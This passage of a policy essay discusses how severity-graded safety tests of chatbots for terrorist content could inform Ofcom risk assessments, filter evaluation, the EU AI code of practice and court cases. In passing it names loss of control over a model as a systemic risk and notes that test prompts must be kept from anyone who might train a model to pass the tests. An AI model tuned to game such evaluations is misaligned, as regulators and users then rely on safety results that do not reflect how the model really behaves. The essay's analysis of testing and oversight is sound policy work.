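In its existing risk assessment guidance, Britain's Ofcom asks services to rate each kind of illegal content as a negligible, low, medium or high risk, based on its likelihood and impact. The guidance lists product testing among the further evidence a service can use. A chatbot provider already under the Online Safety Act could therefore submit graded test results now, but it would have to explain how it turned a failure rate into one of the four ratings, because the guidance contains no formula for this.

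Providers of standalone chatbots will have to wait for regulations under section 216A. The UK government says those regulations may require Ofcom to cover AI services in its register of risks and its risk profiles, which describe the features that make some types of service riskier. Published tests could help Ofcom write these. For example, the finding that risk rises during long conversations might justify treating persistent memory as a risk factor. Ofcom could also say in its guidance how many requests, languages and repetitions it expects tests to include, which would make providers' results easier to compare.

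Severity-graded tests could also help assess filters. In November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) confirmed that the regulator would recommend fingerprint matching for terrorist material. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on technology to detect a wider range of harms. A test with known answers at each severity level would show whether a filter misses mostly vague praise or mostly attack instructions, and how much journalism it blocks.

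Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, seems an obvious place for severity levels. For each systemic risk, a company must normally set measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain when it would consider the risk unacceptable.

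These tiers mainly describe what a model is able to do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whereas a graded test records what the model does when someone asks. Hadley makes the same distinction in arguing that a model's capability limits how dangerous it can be, while its safeguards determine how much of that capability a terrorist can use. But the code allows companies to add measures of a model's tendencies to their tiers, so graded results could have a supporting role.

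The code names four specific systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Heath points out that terrorism is not among them. Instructions for a chemical weapon are clearly relevant, and propaganda that a model produced for a mass audience might count as harmful manipulation, though a single leaflet almost certainly would not. A company must also look for other systemic risks, so it could add terrorism itself. However, Heath found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate area in their own risk frameworks.

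Heath wants regular tests dedicated to terrorism and a shared channel for reporting how terrorists misuse models. Testers could base their requests on real cases reported through the channel, which would make the tests more realistic. The channel would also have to keep those requests away from anyone who might train a model to pass the tests.

### Where the results could not count

Test results are almost irrelevant to the procedure for a removal order, which concerns one public item. If someone shares the leaflet, the provider can't keep it online by showing that its model refuses 99.9% of similar requests.

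Severity-graded testing is also of limited use to a court deciding whether one output is illegal. A model's failure rate doesn't show whether a particular leaflet creates a danger of an attack, or whether the person who posted it meant to recruit supporters or warn students. A grader's severity rating is at most an opinion about the leaflet's wording.

Test results are more relevant when a court judges the provider's conduct, as in a British case about recklessness or an American one about negligence. Records showing that the provider tested carefully and fixed failures promptly would help its defence, but a report showing that it found five grave failures and released the model unchanged would help the prosecutor or plaintiff.

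That could discourage providers from testing thoroughly, because a company that never tests has no damaging report to disclose. Australia's current standard avoids part of this problem by making tests compulsory for high-impact services. A regulator could go further and penalise a provider for failing to test or to act on the results, but not merely because a test found something.
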